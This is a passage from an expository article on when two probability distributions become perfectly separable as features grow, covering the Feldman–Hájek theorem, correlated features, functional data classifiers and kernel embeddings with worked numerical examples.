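Rescaling is effective because it changes every direction by the same proportion, which a mean shift usually doesn't do. Moving the mean by any amount along finitely many axes adds only finitely many terms to the sum of squares, so the shift lies in the Cameron–Martin space. The shift δ_i = 1/i also lies in this space.

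But this space is also very small, in the sense that random draws from the Gaussian itself almost surely lie outside it, as Vidal (2026) points out in *An Operator-Theoretic Characterization of Gaussian Measure Singularity Under Mean Shifts*. A draw is typically about one standard deviation from the mean on every axis, so the sum of its squared distances, measured in standard deviations, is infinite. If you draw one point from class A (centred at zero), divide it by a million and use the result as the mean of class B, the two classes are mutually singular with probability one.

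### Does every difference separate perfectly?

People sometimes overstate the Feldman–Hájek theorem as saying that in infinite dimensions any difference, however small, makes two classes perfectly separable. Michelucci and Venturini do this in their paper on spectra, writing that "even the smallest difference in mean or covariance" makes two Gaussians mutually singular. They are more careful in the abstract, where they write that tiny differences "may become perfectly separable" in high-dimensional spaces.

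With infinitely many features, two distributions may or may not become perfectly separable, and the theorem gives the conditions for each outcome. If only one feature differs, by one standard deviation, accuracy stays at 69% however many features are added. If the i-th feature differs by 1/i standard deviations, accuracy levels off at 74%.

Some arbitrarily small differences separate the classes perfectly, but not all do. Suppose one class is a Gaussian with variance 1/i² on axis i, and the other is the same Gaussian with its mean shifted by 0.01/i^1.5 along each axis. The shifts are 0.01/√i standard deviations, and their squares sum to infinity, so the classes are mutually singular even though the mean has moved a total distance of only 0.011. If the mean moves the same distance along the first axis alone, the classes are equivalent, and the best accuracy is 50.2% for any number of features.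 Santoro and colleagues write that an arbitrarily small shift can produce singularity if it is "not sufficiently smooth", meaning that it doesn't fade quickly enough along the axes where the data hardly vary.

To claim that two distributions become singular in the infinite-dimensional limit, one has to show that the relevant sum is infinite. Michelucci (2026), in *The Feldman-Hájek Dichotomy for Countable Gaussian Mixtures*, describes singularity as a condition "almost always satisfied" in this limit. This is true of a uniform rescaling and of a mean shift drawn at random from the noise, but real differences between classes don't arise in that way. A difference may affect only a few features or fade along the later axes, and the theorem does not imply that either case is rare.

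The popular reading is also too narrow, because it mentions only means and covariances. *Optimal Bayes Classifiers for Functional Data and Density Ratios* (2016) gives an example of two non-Gaussian classes that have the same means and covariances but are still perfectly separable. This is a counterexample to Michelucci and Venturini's argument that the Gaussian theorem is a valid guide for other data too, because means and covariances largely govern the geometry of high-dimensional data.

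Kakutani's theorem shows how small differences in each feature can make two classes perfectly separable. Suppose the features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and follow a Gaussian distribution in class A and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, in class B. The affinity between the classes is 0.985 for each feature. With 300 features the joint affinity is about 0.011, so the Bayes error is at most 0.6%, and it approaches zero as the number of features grows. A classifier that assumes both classes are Gaussian could not separate them, because their means and variances are the same.

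### What the limit implies for a finite number of features

Two Gaussians that vary in every direction of a finite-dimensional space are equivalent, because both give positive density to every point and all the sums in the conditions are finite. They are equivalent whether the best possible accuracy is 51% or 99.9999%, so at any finite d the theorem doesn't distinguish a nearly useless classifier from an almost perfect one. Exceptions occur only when a Gaussian doesn't vary in every direction. For example, if two features always add up to exactly 1 in class A and exactly 1.01 in class B, the classes are mutually singular with d = 2.

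If the classes are singular in the limit, some finite number of features is enough to reach any accuracy below 100%, but there is no bound on how large that number can be. With δ_i = 0.01/√i, the best possible accuracy with a million features is only 50.8%, and reaching 99% takes a number of features that has about 94,000 digits. With δ_i = 10/i, the classes are equivalent in the limit, yet the first feature alone is enough to make fewer than one error in three million cases.

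The theorem is also hard to apply to real data because a finite set of features, such as a spectrum with 1,000 intensities, can be extended to an infinite list in many ways. If all the later features have the same distribution in both classes, independently of the first 1,000, the extended classes are equivalent. If each later feature adds an independent difference of 0.1 standard deviations, they are mutually singular. Both extensions agree with the original 1,000 intensities, so those intensities can't determine which limit is right. Michelucci and Venturini treat very high dimension as a good approximation to infinite dimension, which makes sense only once we specify how the features continue. For a given d, it is better to calculate or bound the overlap directly, using D or the affinity.

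### Mixtures of Gaussians

Many classes contain several kinds of case, and a *Gaussian mixture* is a simple model of such a class. Each data point comes from one of the mixture's Gaussian components, chosen at random with fixed probabilities called weights. Michelucci extended the Feldman–Hájek result to mixtures with countably many components, meaning either finitely many or an infinite list. He proved that two such mixtures are mutually singular if every component of one is mutually singular with every component of the other.

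The proof combines many sets into one that separates the two classes. For each component i of class A and component j of class B, there is a set A_ij with probability one under i and zero under j.

1. Fix i, and let S_i be the set of points that belong to A_ij for every j. Countably many events of probability one all happen together with probability one, so S_i has probability one under component i.
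2. S_i lies inside each A_ij, so it has probability zero under every component j of class B.
3. Combine the sets S_i for all i. The combined set has probability one under every component of class A. Under each component of class B it has probability zero, because countably many zeros add up to zero.

Michelucci's printed proof has a slip at step 2. It bounds S_i by the union of the sets A_ij, and that union can have probability one under a component of class B. The theorem still holds because S_i lies inside each A_ij.

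A single equivalent pair of components, one from each class, rules out perfect separation if both have positive weight. Any set with probability one under class A must have probability one under each of its positive-weight components. The set then also has probability one under the equivalent component of class B, so its probability under class B is at least that component's weight. Unlike two single Gaussians, two mixtures can therefore be neither equivalent nor perfectly separable, which Michelucci calls the "mixed case".

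For example, suppose 10% of each class comes from the same Gaussian component, and all the other components are mutually singular with everything in the opposite class. With 1,000 cases from each class and infinitely many features, the best classifier gets the 1,800 unshared cases right. It can only guess on the 200 shared ones, and gets about 100 of them wrong. Its error is 100 in 2,000, or 5%, which agrees with the formula (1 − TV)/2 for a total variation distance of 0.9. Adding more features of the same kind can't lower this error.

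If the shared component has different weights in the two classes, the smaller weight determines the minimum error. Suppose the component supplies 10% of class A and 30% of class B. The best classifier then assigns all of the component's points to class B and misclassifies 100 cases from class A, so the error is again 5%.

Michelucci describes the equivalent components as the part of the data that is "mathematically inseparable". This is true if the components are identical, but equivalent components can differ. If the two 10% components are Gaussians with means one standard deviation apart, the best classifier gets 69% of their points right, and the error floor drops from 5% to 3.1%. If the means are ten standard deviations apart, the floor is about three errors in 100 million, which is negligible in practice.

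### Does the result cover nearly any data?

Gaussian mixtures can approximate a very wide range of distributions. Michelucci concludes that his result extends to nearly any data set that such a mixture can model. Michelucci and Venturini go further and expect almost perfect classification for "basically every dataset" as the number of dimensions goes to infinity, although they allow that the classifier and the data may limit this.

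Two distributions can be mutually singular even when they are very close in the usual sense of approximation, which means that every bounded, continuous function of the data has nearly the same average under both. Suppose classes A and B are the same infinite-dimensional Gaussian, centred at zero, so no classifier can beat 50%. Suppose we then approximate class B by multiplying every feature by 1.001, then 1.0001, then 1.00001. The approximations get arbitrarily close to class B, yet each is mutually singular with class A. Anyone who looked only at the approximations would wrongly predict perfect accuracy for two identical classes.

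A stricter approximation avoids this problem. If each mixture is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of its class, the Bayes error for the mixtures is within 0.01 of the true one. But in infinite dimensions, mixtures can't always get that close. The endless black-and-white images from the start of this section are at a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, from every countable Gaussian mixture. A Gaussian component with any spread in even one pixel produces a value of exactly 0 or 1 there with probability zero. A component with no spread is a single fixed image, and every single image has probability zero when the pixels are infinitely many coin tosses.

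With finitely many features, a mixture can closely approximate, in total variation, any distribution that has a density. But the mixture's components may have to change each time a feature is added, so there may be no single pair of infinite-dimensional mixtures to which the theorem applies.

Even if both classes are exactly Gaussian mixtures, one still has to check every pair of components across the two classes. Suppose 10% of the scans in each of two medical classes are blank, with the same detector noise. Those scans form a shared component, and adding pixels of the same kind won't help tell which class a blank scan came from.

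## What if the features are correlated?

Real features are rarely independent. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a change of lighting alters all of them at once. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, a single formula covers every such case. Let μ be the list of differences between the class means, one for each feature. Let Σ be the *covariance matrix*, a table of every feature's variance and every pair's covariance. The Mahalanobis distance D then satisfies

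D² = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

and the best accuracy is still Φ(D/2). If the features are independent with variance 1, Σ⁻¹ drops out and D² is the sum of the squared differences, as before.

The formula comes from finding the weighted sum of features that best separates the classes. With weights w, the class averages differ by wᵀμ and the noise has variance wᵀΣw. The squared difference divided by the variance is largest when w = Σ⁻¹μ, where it equals μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. A feature's best weight therefore depends on how its noise correlates with the noise in other features, as well as on its own difference between the class averages.

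Two features are enough to see the effect. Suppose each has variance 1 and their correlation is either 0 or 0.9:

| Difference in feature 1 | Difference in feature 2 | Best accuracy, correlation 0 | Best accuracy, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 76% | 70% |
| 1 | 0 | 69% | 87% |
| 1 | −1 | 76% | 99% |

In the middle row, feature 2 has the same distribution in both classes, so it is useless alone. It still raises accuracy from 69% to 87% because it contains most of the noise in feature 1. Subtracting 0.9 times feature 2 from feature 1 removes that noise without changing the difference between the classes. In the top row, subtraction would also remove most of the difference, so correlation lowers accuracy.

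### Noise that all the features share

Suppose each of d features has variance 1, every pair has correlation ρ, and every feature differs by δ in the same direction. This is what happens when each feature is the sum of its own noise, with variance 1 − ρ, and a common term with variance ρ, such as the brightness of the lamp. The total of the features differs by dδ between the classes, and its variance is d + d(d − 1)ρ. Dividing the squared gap by the variance gives

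D² = dδ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

As d grows, this levels off at δ²/ρ. Averaging removes each feature's own noise but not the common term, and a shift of every feature by δ looks just like a slightly brighter lamp. Any number of such features separates the distributions no better than 1/ρ independent ones would. For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, that is ten independent features, and accuracy never exceeds 56%.

Very small correlations can greatly reduce accuracy, because they add up just as small differences do. With 10,000 features, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.001, the best possible accuracy is 93%, compared with more than 99.9999% for independent features. Measuring a correlation that small reliably for a single pair of features would take millions of data points.

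The same correlation helps if the differences alternate in sign, with +δ on one feature and −δ on the next. The best rule then adds half the features and subtracts the other half, so the common term cancels. For an even number of features, D² = dδ²/(1 − ρ), which is larger than for independent features. With ρ = 0.5, D² is the same as for twice as many independent features.

The ceiling at δ²/ρ therefore applies only when the differences are equal, or at least even out as features are added. Suppose half the features differ by 0.10 and the other half by 0.12, again with ρ = 0.1. The common term can reproduce the average shift of 0.11 but not the variation around it. The best accuracy is 71% with 10,000 features and above 99.9999% with a million. Reaching these accuracies requires knowing which features have the larger shift, and simply adding up the features gives only about 57%.

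### Correlation that fades with distance

In a spectrum or a sound recording, nearby values are usually more alike than distant ones. In a simple model, the correlation between two features is ρ raised to the power of the distance between them. With ρ = 0.95, neighbours have correlation 0.95 and features 20 places apart have correlation 0.36.

To see how much each feature adds, subtract ρ times the feature before it. What remains is fresh noise with variance 1 − ρ², independent of everything earlier. If every feature differs by δ, the remainder differs by δ(1 − ρ). Each new feature therefore adds

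δ²(1 − ρ)² / (1 − ρ²) = δ²(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

to D². For ρ = 0.95 this is 1/39 of what an independent feature would add, so the same accuracy takes about 39 times as many features. With δ = 0.1, reaching 99% takes about 84,000 features, up from roughly 2,200.

This kind of correlation slows separation down without stopping it. The table gives the best accuracy for equal differences of δ = 0.1:

| Features (d) | Independent | Fading correlation, 0.95 per step | Common correlation of 0.1 |
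|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 69% | 54% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 60% | 56% |
| 10,000 | above 99.9999% | 79% | 56% |
| 100,000 | above 99.9999% | 99.4% | 56% |

With only 100 features, the fading correlation is the worse of the two, although it has no ceiling. The effect again reverses if the differences alternate in sign. The remainder then differs by δ(1 + ρ), each feature adds 39 times as much as an independent one, and 57 features are enough for 99% accuracy.

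### When correlation makes no difference

Correlation can also leave the Bayes error unchanged. Suppose both classes are Gaussian with mean zero, class A has covariance Σ, and class B has covariance 1.21Σ, so that every standard deviation is 10% larger. Multiplying each data point by Σ^(−½), the matrix whose square is Σ⁻¹, is called *whitening*. It gives class A uncorrelated features with variance 1, and class B uncorrelated features with variance 1.21. Multiplying by Σ^½ reverses it, so whitening loses no information and the Bayes error is the same before and after.

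This leaves the earlier problem of independent features with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, so the best accuracy with 5,000 features is still 99.9999%, whatever the correlations were. The result requires only that Σ has an inverse, which means that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

The classifier needs to take the correlation into account. With 5,000 features and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, a rule that adds up the raw squares is right at most about 89% of the time, because the term the features share makes the total vary widely from one case to the next.

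*On Perfect Classification for Gaussian Processes* (Cuesta-Albertos and Dutta, 2016) turns whitening into a general classifier. For each class, the rule subtracts the class mean from the new case, whitens the result with that class's covariance, and averages the squares. The average tends to 1 for the case's true class, so the rule picks the class whose average is closer to 1. If the means are equal and one covariance is *a* times the other, the average for the wrong class tends to *a* or 1/*a*, and the error goes to zero.

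Their rule can fail when the covariances are equal. In one of their examples, the means differ by 1/√i standard deviations along axis i. This is a case from the previous section, in which a weighted sum of the features separates the classes perfectly in the limit. But the average of the squared differences tends to zero, so the rule based on averages becomes useless.

Whitening removes only correlation. This makes Gaussian features independent, but other features can be uncorrelated and still depend on one another. Suppose each image has its own contrast, a random factor that multiplies all its whitened features, and the logarithm of this factor is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 in both classes. The features stay uncorrelated, but the contrast varies between images by much more than the 10% difference in spread between the classes. Even with infinitely many features, which would allow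 an exact measurement of an image's overall spread, the best accuracy would be only 54%.

### Curves sampled ever more finely

The number of features is often a choice. An instrument can record a one-second signal at 100 points or at 100,000. Statisticians call such data *functional data* because each data point is a curve, a function of time or wavelength. Finer sampling adds features, but neighbouring features are then closer together and so more alike.

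Suppose the correlation between two values of a one-second signal is e^(−10t), where t is the time between them in seconds, and the whole curve is higher by δ in class B. As the sampling gets finer, D² approaches 6δ², so the entire curve separates the classes only as well as six independent features would. With δ = 0.1, the best accuracy is 55%. Finer sampling brings neighbouring values closer together in time, so their correlation rises towards 1. In the previous table it stayed at 0.95 because new features extended the signal instead.

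A clean example is Brownian motion, a continuous random path that starts at zero and whose changes over separate intervals are independent Gaussians, each with variance equal to the length of the interval. The path's values at different times are correlated, but its changes over separate intervals are not, so replacing the values with the changes is a form of whitening.

Let class A be Brownian motion on the interval from 0 to 1, and let class B be the same with an added drift of slope 1. Divide the interval into n equal steps. In each step the drift adds 1/n and the noise has standard deviation 1/√n, so the classes differ by 1/√n standard deviations. Summing the squares of these differences over the n steps gives D² = 1 for every n. The best accuracy is therefore 69%, whether the path is recorded at a million points or only at the end. The final value has mean 0 in class A and 1 in class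 B, with standard deviation 1 in both, and the rest of the path gives no further information about the class.

For a general difference m(t) between the mean paths, starting at zero, D² is the integral of the squared slope m′(t)² over the interval. A constant slope of 5 would allow 99.4% accuracy. Perfect separation requires the integral to be infinite, as it is for m(t) = √t, whose slope is infinite at t = 0. Even then, a million equally spaced samples allow only about 85% accuracy, because most of the information is in ever smaller intervals near zero.

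A difference in volatility, by contrast, lets an endlessly fine recording identify the class with certainty. If class B has volatility 1.1 instead of 1, its changes are 10% larger on average. Dividing each change by the square root of the step length gives independent features with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, as in the whitening example. As the steps get shorter, the sum of the squared changes (before this division) approaches 1 in one class and 1.21 in the other. For volatilities of 1 and 1.01, reaching 99% accuracy takes roughly 110,000 samples.

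Differences in drift and in volatility both look small on a plot of a few paths. Finer sampling helps with volatility because each short step is a new measurement of volatility, while the drift in a short step is tiny compared with the noise.

### "Near perfect classification"

Delaigle and Hall (2012), in *Achieving near perfect classification for functional data*, brought this effect to the attention of statisticians who work with curves. They considered two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, where θ_j is the variance along axis j and μ_j is the difference between the means along it. If the sum of μ_j²/θ_j is infinite, the error of some sequence of classifiers goes to zero. They wrote that this "never holds for finite dimensional data, except in pathological cases".

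Whether curves meet the condition depends on how fast the two sequences shrink. *Fast Convergence on Perfect Classification for Functional Data* (2021) gives an example in which the variances θ_j shrink like 1/j^α and the mean-difference coefficients μ_j shrink like 1/j^β, so a larger β means a smoother mean difference. The condition then holds when 2β − α ≤ 1. Perfect classification is therefore easier when the mean difference is rough and the variances shrink fast. For Brownian motion α is 2, so β can be at most 1.5. A mean difference of √t has β = 1.5 and just meets the condition, but a steady drift has β = 2 and is too smooth.

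Delaigle and Hall proposed a fairly simple "centroid classifier":

1. Estimate the mean curve of each class and the axes along which the curves vary.
2. Build a weighting curve ψ that gives axis j the weight μ_j/θ_j.
3. Multiply the new curve by ψ and integrate, which reduces it to one number. Do the same with the two mean curves.
4. Choose the class whose number is closer.

The weights μ_j/θ_j are the components of Σ⁻¹μ in the Mahalanobis formula. The later variances are tiny and hard to estimate, and dividing by them magnifies the errors, so the classifier uses only a limited number of axes, chosen by cross-validation (repeated testing on held-back training data). *Continuum centroid classifier for functional data* (2021) points out that ψ is also the slope in a linear regression of the class label on the curve. This allows a second version of the classifier, which replaces the axes of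 greatest variance (principal components) with directions related to the label, found by partial least squares.

José Berrendero, Antonio Cuevas and José Torrecilla, in *On the use of reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces in functional classification*, reprint the error rates for two of Delaigle and Hall's data sets, the easiest and the hardest. The wheat data are 100 near-infrared spectra, split by whether the protein content is above 15. The phoneme data are 1,717 sound spectra of the vowels "aa" and "ao". Each error below is an average over 200 random splits into training and test curves:

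| Data | Training curves, both classes together | Centroid with ψ, principal components | Centroid with ψ, partial least squares | Ordinary centroid rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 30 | 0.89% | 0.46% | 15.0% |
| Wheat | 50 | 0.22% | 0.06% | 14.4% |
| Phoneme | 30 | 22.5% | 24.2% | 23.7% |
| Phoneme | 50 | 20.8% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Phoneme | 100 | 20.0% | 20.1% | 23.4% |

The ordinary rule projects the data onto principal components and compares distances to the class means. On the wheat data, choosing the right direction instead cuts the error from about 15% to below 1%. This is good evidence that allowing for covariance matters. It is weaker evidence that many small differences are adding up, because Berrendero and colleagues got an error of 0.02% on the same data, with 50 training curves, from a single point on each curve. Both teams had first taken derivatives of the spectra, which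 subtracts neighbouring values and so removes much of the noise they share.

The vowels remain hard for every method in the table. An error of 20% could mean that the two distributions overlap or that better classifiers exist, and these results don't show which. *Optimal Imperfect Classification for Gaussian Functional Data* (Wang, Shang and Cao, 2021) argues that perfect classification is often impossible in practice.

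### What the condition means

Berrendero and colleagues showed that Delaigle and Hall had found a case of the Feldman–Hájek theorem. The sum of μ_j²/θ_j is infinite exactly when the mean difference lies outside the Cameron–Martin space. When it is finite, the Bayes error is

1 − Φ(‖m‖_K / 2)

Here m is the difference between the mean curves, and ‖m‖_K is its length in the Cameron–Martin space for the covariance K, which is the Mahalanobis distance for whole curves. They also proved that a singular problem is the limit of a sequence of equivalent problems, whose best classification rules are known and have errors that tend to zero.

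Their approach also covers a case in which the classes overlap but the weighting curve ψ doesn't exist. For ψ to be an ordinary function, the sum of μ_j²/θ_j² must be finite, which is a stronger requirement than the one for overlap. Brownian motion with a drift of slope 1 fails it, because every term of that sum equals 2. The best rule there uses only the path's final value, choosing "B" if it is above 0.5. This puts all the weight on one instant, which no ordinary function can do.

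The best rule often needs each curve's value at only a few points. In one of their simulations, both classes are Brownian motions and the difference between the class means is piecewise linear. The best rule there uses the path at no more than six time points, so recording it at thousands of others can't reduce the error below the Bayes rate of 15.9%.

The theorem assumes Gaussian curves. *Optimal Bayes Classifiers for Functional Data and Density Ratios*, by Xiongtao Dai, Hans-Georg Müller and Fang Yao, relaxes this, assuming instead that both classes share the same axes and that a curve's coordinates along them are independent. Under mild further conditions, perfect classification is possible if either the squared mean differences (in standard deviations) or the squared relative differences in variance have an infinite sum, though neither condition is necessary.

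Their counterexample uses the Gaussian and Laplace classes from the previous section, which have equal means and variances. The log-likelihood ratio of Gaussian to Laplace averages +0.056 per coordinate in the Gaussian class and −0.072 in the Laplace class. Summed over 300 coordinates, it averages about 17 and −22, with standard deviations of about 5 and 9.

Their simulations also show how far trained classifiers can fall short. In one, the difference between the class means is a straight line, and each curve has 50 random components whose variances shrink exponentially. Without measurement noise, D would be above 40 and the classes would have practically no overlap. With slight noise and 100 training curves, the best method in the comparison misclassified 38% of new curves. Smoothing the curves beforehand reduced the lowest error to 25%. Much of the separation is in components with so little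 variance that measurement noise hides them, and the classifier has to estimate the remaining components from few examples.

Near-perfect classification can also be detected from the *kurtosis* of the data, a measure based on fourth powers. Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have the same covariance, and we project all the curves onto one direction. If the projection separates the classes completely, the values cluster around two points and the kurtosis is close to 1, its lowest possible value. A single Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. *Functional independent component analysis by choice of norm* (Vidal, Leman and Aguilera, 2024) proves that the kurtosis tends to 1 exactly when near-perfect classification becomes attainable. In 2026, Vidal constructed related fourth-power quantities that grow without limit exactly when the classes are mutually singular. These are new ways to detect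 the same boundary, the Cameron–Martin condition.

### Intrinsic dimension

Although 10,000 correlated features can be worth only ten independent ones, replacing d with some "true" number of dimensions is not enough to predict separation, which can be poor even when that number is large. *Relative Intrinsic Dimensionality Is Intrinsic to Learning* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows why with a simple experiment.

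If the points of each class are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the two balls are a distance ε apart, the best classifier is a flat boundary halfway between the centres. In high dimensions its accuracy is almost 100% when ε is above a critical value, and falls sharply towards 50% below it. High dimension is therefore not sufficient for separability, even though the balls fill all their dimensions evenly and compressing the data would not reveal a smaller "true" dimension. It is not necessary either, because when ε is at least 2 the balls don't overlap and the classes are separable even in one dimension.

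The critical value follows from the earlier arithmetic. Along the line between the centres, points in a d-dimensional ball have a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 2), so the centres are ε√(d + 2) standard deviations apart. In 10,000 dimensions, accuracy is about 52% for ε = 0.001, 69% for ε = 0.01 and 99% for ε = 0.047. The drop looks sudden on a plot where ε runs from 0 to 2 because the same gradual change in Φ(D/2) as before happens within a narrow range of ε.

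Sutton and colleagues define *intrinsic dimension* through separability. Their definition uses two random points, x and y, from a distribution, and the plane through y perpendicular to the line from a chosen centre to y. If x falls on or beyond this plane with probability 1/2^(n+1), the distribution has intrinsic dimension n. For a uniform distribution in a d-dimensional ball, with the ball's centre as the chosen centre, n is exactly d.

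For the Gaussian examples, with the centre at the mean, this definition gives an intrinsic dimension of about 5,000 when the 10,000 features are independent. When every pair of features has a correlation of 0.1, it gives about 35, and adding more features hardly changes that. But the intrinsic dimension of each class doesn't determine how well two classes separate. In this correlated noise, equal differences of 0.1 allow 56% accuracy, while differences of the same size with alternating signs allow more than 99.9999%, even though each class has an intrinsic dimension of about 35 in both cases.

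Separability depends on how the difference between the classes lies relative to the noise. The paper therefore adds a *relative* intrinsic dimension, defined by drawing x from one class and y from the other, and uses both kinds of dimension to derive upper and lower bounds on the success rate of a simple linear classifier. The bounds are most useful for very small training sets. If a classifier trained on one example correctly classifies a new member of that example's class with probability 0.9, the bounds for ten examples already range from 35% to almost 100%.

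## Can mapping the data into more dimensions separate any two distributions?

We can make new features from old ones by taking squares, products or more complicated functions of them. In the earlier example of a disc inside a ring, no straight line separates the classes in the original features, x₁ and x₂. But if we add x₁² and x₂² as features, the sum x₁² + x₂² is small for the disc and large for the ring, so a linear rule separates them perfectly.

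The new features make the right rule easier to express, but they don't reduce the overlap between the classes, which was already zero. A recent theorem turns any two different continuous distributions, however much they overlap, into a perfectly separable pair of distributions in infinitely many dimensions. The data doesn't come from that new pair, so the theorem doesn't show that the data can be perfectly separated.

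### Kernels and embeddings

A *kernel* is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two data points are by taking the inner product of their lists of features. For a single number x, the kernel (1 + xx′)² expands to 1 + 2xx′ + x²x′², which is the inner product of (1, √2x, x²) and (1, √2x′, x′²). These lists are points in the kernel's *feature space*, which here has three dimensions. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) needs infinitely many dimensions. Many methods use only the inner products, so the computer can run them without writing out the features.

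One can also picture the mapped data point as a function. The Gaussian kernel turns the number x into a bell-shaped bump centred at x.

The *mean embedding* of a distribution is the average of its mapped points. With the three-feature kernel, it contains only the mean and the mean square, so all distributions with the same mean and variance have the same mean embedding. With the Gaussian kernel, it is an average of bumps that looks like a smoothed version of the density. Different distributions always have different mean embeddings under this kernel. The Gaussian kernel is also *universal*, meaning weighted sums of its bumps can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

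The *covariance embedding* is an infinite table that holds the average product of every pair of features. (These are averages of the raw products, without first subtracting the means.)

### The separation theorem

Santoro and colleagues use the two embeddings of a distribution P to construct a Gaussian on the feature space. Its mean is the mean embedding m_P and its covariance is the covariance embedding S_P. They prove that for continuous distributions P and Q and a universal kernel,

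P ≠ Q exactly when N(m_P, S_P) and N(m_Q, S_Q) are mutually singular.

By the Feldman–Hájek theorem, the two Gaussians are either equivalent or mutually singular. The new result is that they are equivalent only if P and Q are identical. This holds even when both Gaussians are centred at zero, so the covariance embeddings alone are enough to separate distinct P and Q.

"Continuous" here means that no single data point has positive probability. The first version of the paper, *From Two Sample Testing to Singular Gaussian Discrimination* (2025), stated the theorem for arbitrary distributions, but its proof relied on a lemma that needs this condition, which the 2026 revision adds. Without it, the theorem can fail. For example, if P is a fair coin and Q gives heads 52% of the time, there are only two possible data points, so both Gaussians vary in the same two directions and are equivalent. The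 theorem also fails for the black-and-white images with 10,000 pixels, because the number of possible images is enormous but finite.

The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Mix P and Q in equal shares, and let g(x) be the density of Q divided by the density of the mixture. This ratio lies between 0 and 2, and it equals 1 everywhere only if P = Q.
2. Whiten the feature space with the mixture's covariance embedding. The difference between Q's covariance and the mixture's then becomes a *multiplication operator*, which takes a function f(x) and returns (g(x) − 1)f(x).
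3. The Gaussians can be equivalent only if this operator is Hilbert–Schmidt. Every Hilbert–Schmidt operator is *compact*, so its effect must shrink to zero along any infinite sequence of perpendicular directions.
4. If P ≠ Q, there is a region of positive probability where g differs from 1 by at least some fixed amount, say 0.1. Since no single point has positive probability, we can keep dividing this region and find infinitely many perpendicular functions of length 1 that are zero outside it. The operator returns each of them with a length of at least 0.1, so its effect doesn't shrink and it isn't compact.

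The Gaussians for Q and the mixture are therefore mutually singular. The Gaussians for P and Q are also mutually singular. If they were equivalent, the mixture's Gaussian would be equivalent to both, because its covariance is the average of theirs.

The relative difference doesn't shrink along later directions, as in the earlier example of rescaling a Gaussian by 1.001. Here, a single region where Q is slightly denser than P is enough to produce infinitely many such directions.

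A difference between the mean embeddings can never have this effect. Santoro and colleagues show that its squared Mahalanobis length, measured against the average of the two covariance embeddings, is

D² = ∫ (p/γ − q/γ)² γ dx

where p, q and γ are the densities of P, Q and their equal mixture. Both ratios lie between 0 and 2, so D² is at most 4. (The 2025 version had left open whether it could be infinite.) Two Gaussians that differ only by this shift therefore allow at most Φ(1), or 84%, accuracy, even if P and Q don't overlap at all.

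### Two distributions that overlap heavily

Let P be a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, and let Q be the same Gaussian with its mean moved to 0.1. The best possible accuracy at telling P from Q using one data point is 52%. Their mean embeddings are also about 0.1 standard deviations apart, which again allows 52% accuracy. But the Gaussians constructed from the covariance embeddings are mutually singular, so the Bayes error for distinguishing those Gaussians, rather than P and Q, is zero.

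That zero applies to random draws from the constructed Gaussians, not to mapped data points. Such a draw is an irregular function with a random contribution along each of infinitely many axes, whereas a mapped data point is always one smooth bump. Each Gaussian has the same mean and covariance as the corresponding mapped data, but not the same distribution. The number 0.3 maps to the same bump whether it came from P or from Q, so mapping it adds no information about its source.

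Even for the constructed Gaussians, most of the separation is very hard to observe because it lies along axes where the draws hardly vary. With the Gaussian kernel above, the first 17 axes of the feature space hold all but a ten-millionth of the variance, but the best accuracy using only those axes is at most about 70%. Telling the two distributions apart with certainty requires the infinitely many remaining axes.

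The *data processing inequality* is the principle that processing a signal can't add information to it. Turgeman and Tirer prove the version for classification in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025). If we compute z from a data point x without knowing its class, the Bayes error from z is at least as high as from x. This is because any rule that uses z can be applied to x by computing z first. For the Gaussian kernel the two errors are equal, because x can be recovered from the centre of the bump. In the example, the Bayes error is 48% before and after the mapping. Processing can still help a classifier trained on few examples, as Turgeman and Tirer also prove, but not one built with full knowledge of both distributions.

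### Testing two samples

The theorem is more useful for *two-sample testing*, where we get many data points from each of two sources and have to decide whether the sources have the same distribution. In the one-feature example, we could compare the averages of the two samples, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. With 100 points from each source, this test detects the shift of 0.1 only 11% of the time. With 1,000 points it detects the shift 61% of the time, and with 10,000 almost always.

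The best accuracy on a single new point is still 52%. The test does better because its points come in batches, and all the points in a batch are known to come from the same source. Weak evidence therefore adds up across the points in a batch, as it does across independent features.

Comparing averages works here because we know only the means differ. Kernel tests check for differences of any kind. A standard one uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), the distance between the two mean embeddings. An estimate of its square is the average similarity of pairs within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average similarity of pairs across the samples. Shuffling the source labels many times and recalculating the estimate each time helps show whether the original value is unusually large.

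If a kernel always gives different distributions different mean embeddings, MMD will detect any difference given enough samples, but it may miss one when the sample is limited. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) says such a kernel "guarantees identification, not power". Power, the chance of detecting a real difference, depends on how large the difference is relative to the sampling noise. In high dimensions it also depends on the width of the kernel, since the distances between points tend to be nearly equal.

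Santoro and colleagues ran a small simulation comparing their approach with MMD on two distributions with 50 features, one with a correlation of 0.5 and the other 0.75. They used samples of 75 to 225 points and 100 runs. Santoro and Panaretos (2025) develop the approach into a full test in *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* and try it on a wider range of problems. Their statistic is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two constructed Gaussians, after adding a small constant γ to every variance. If we knew both distributions exactly, shrinking γ would send the statistic to zero when the distributions are the same and to infinity when they differ.

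With real samples, γ can't be zero, because the statistic would then be infinite even when both samples come from the same distribution. Two finite samples from the same continuous distribution have no points in common, so the Gaussians constructed from them vary in different directions and are mutually singular.

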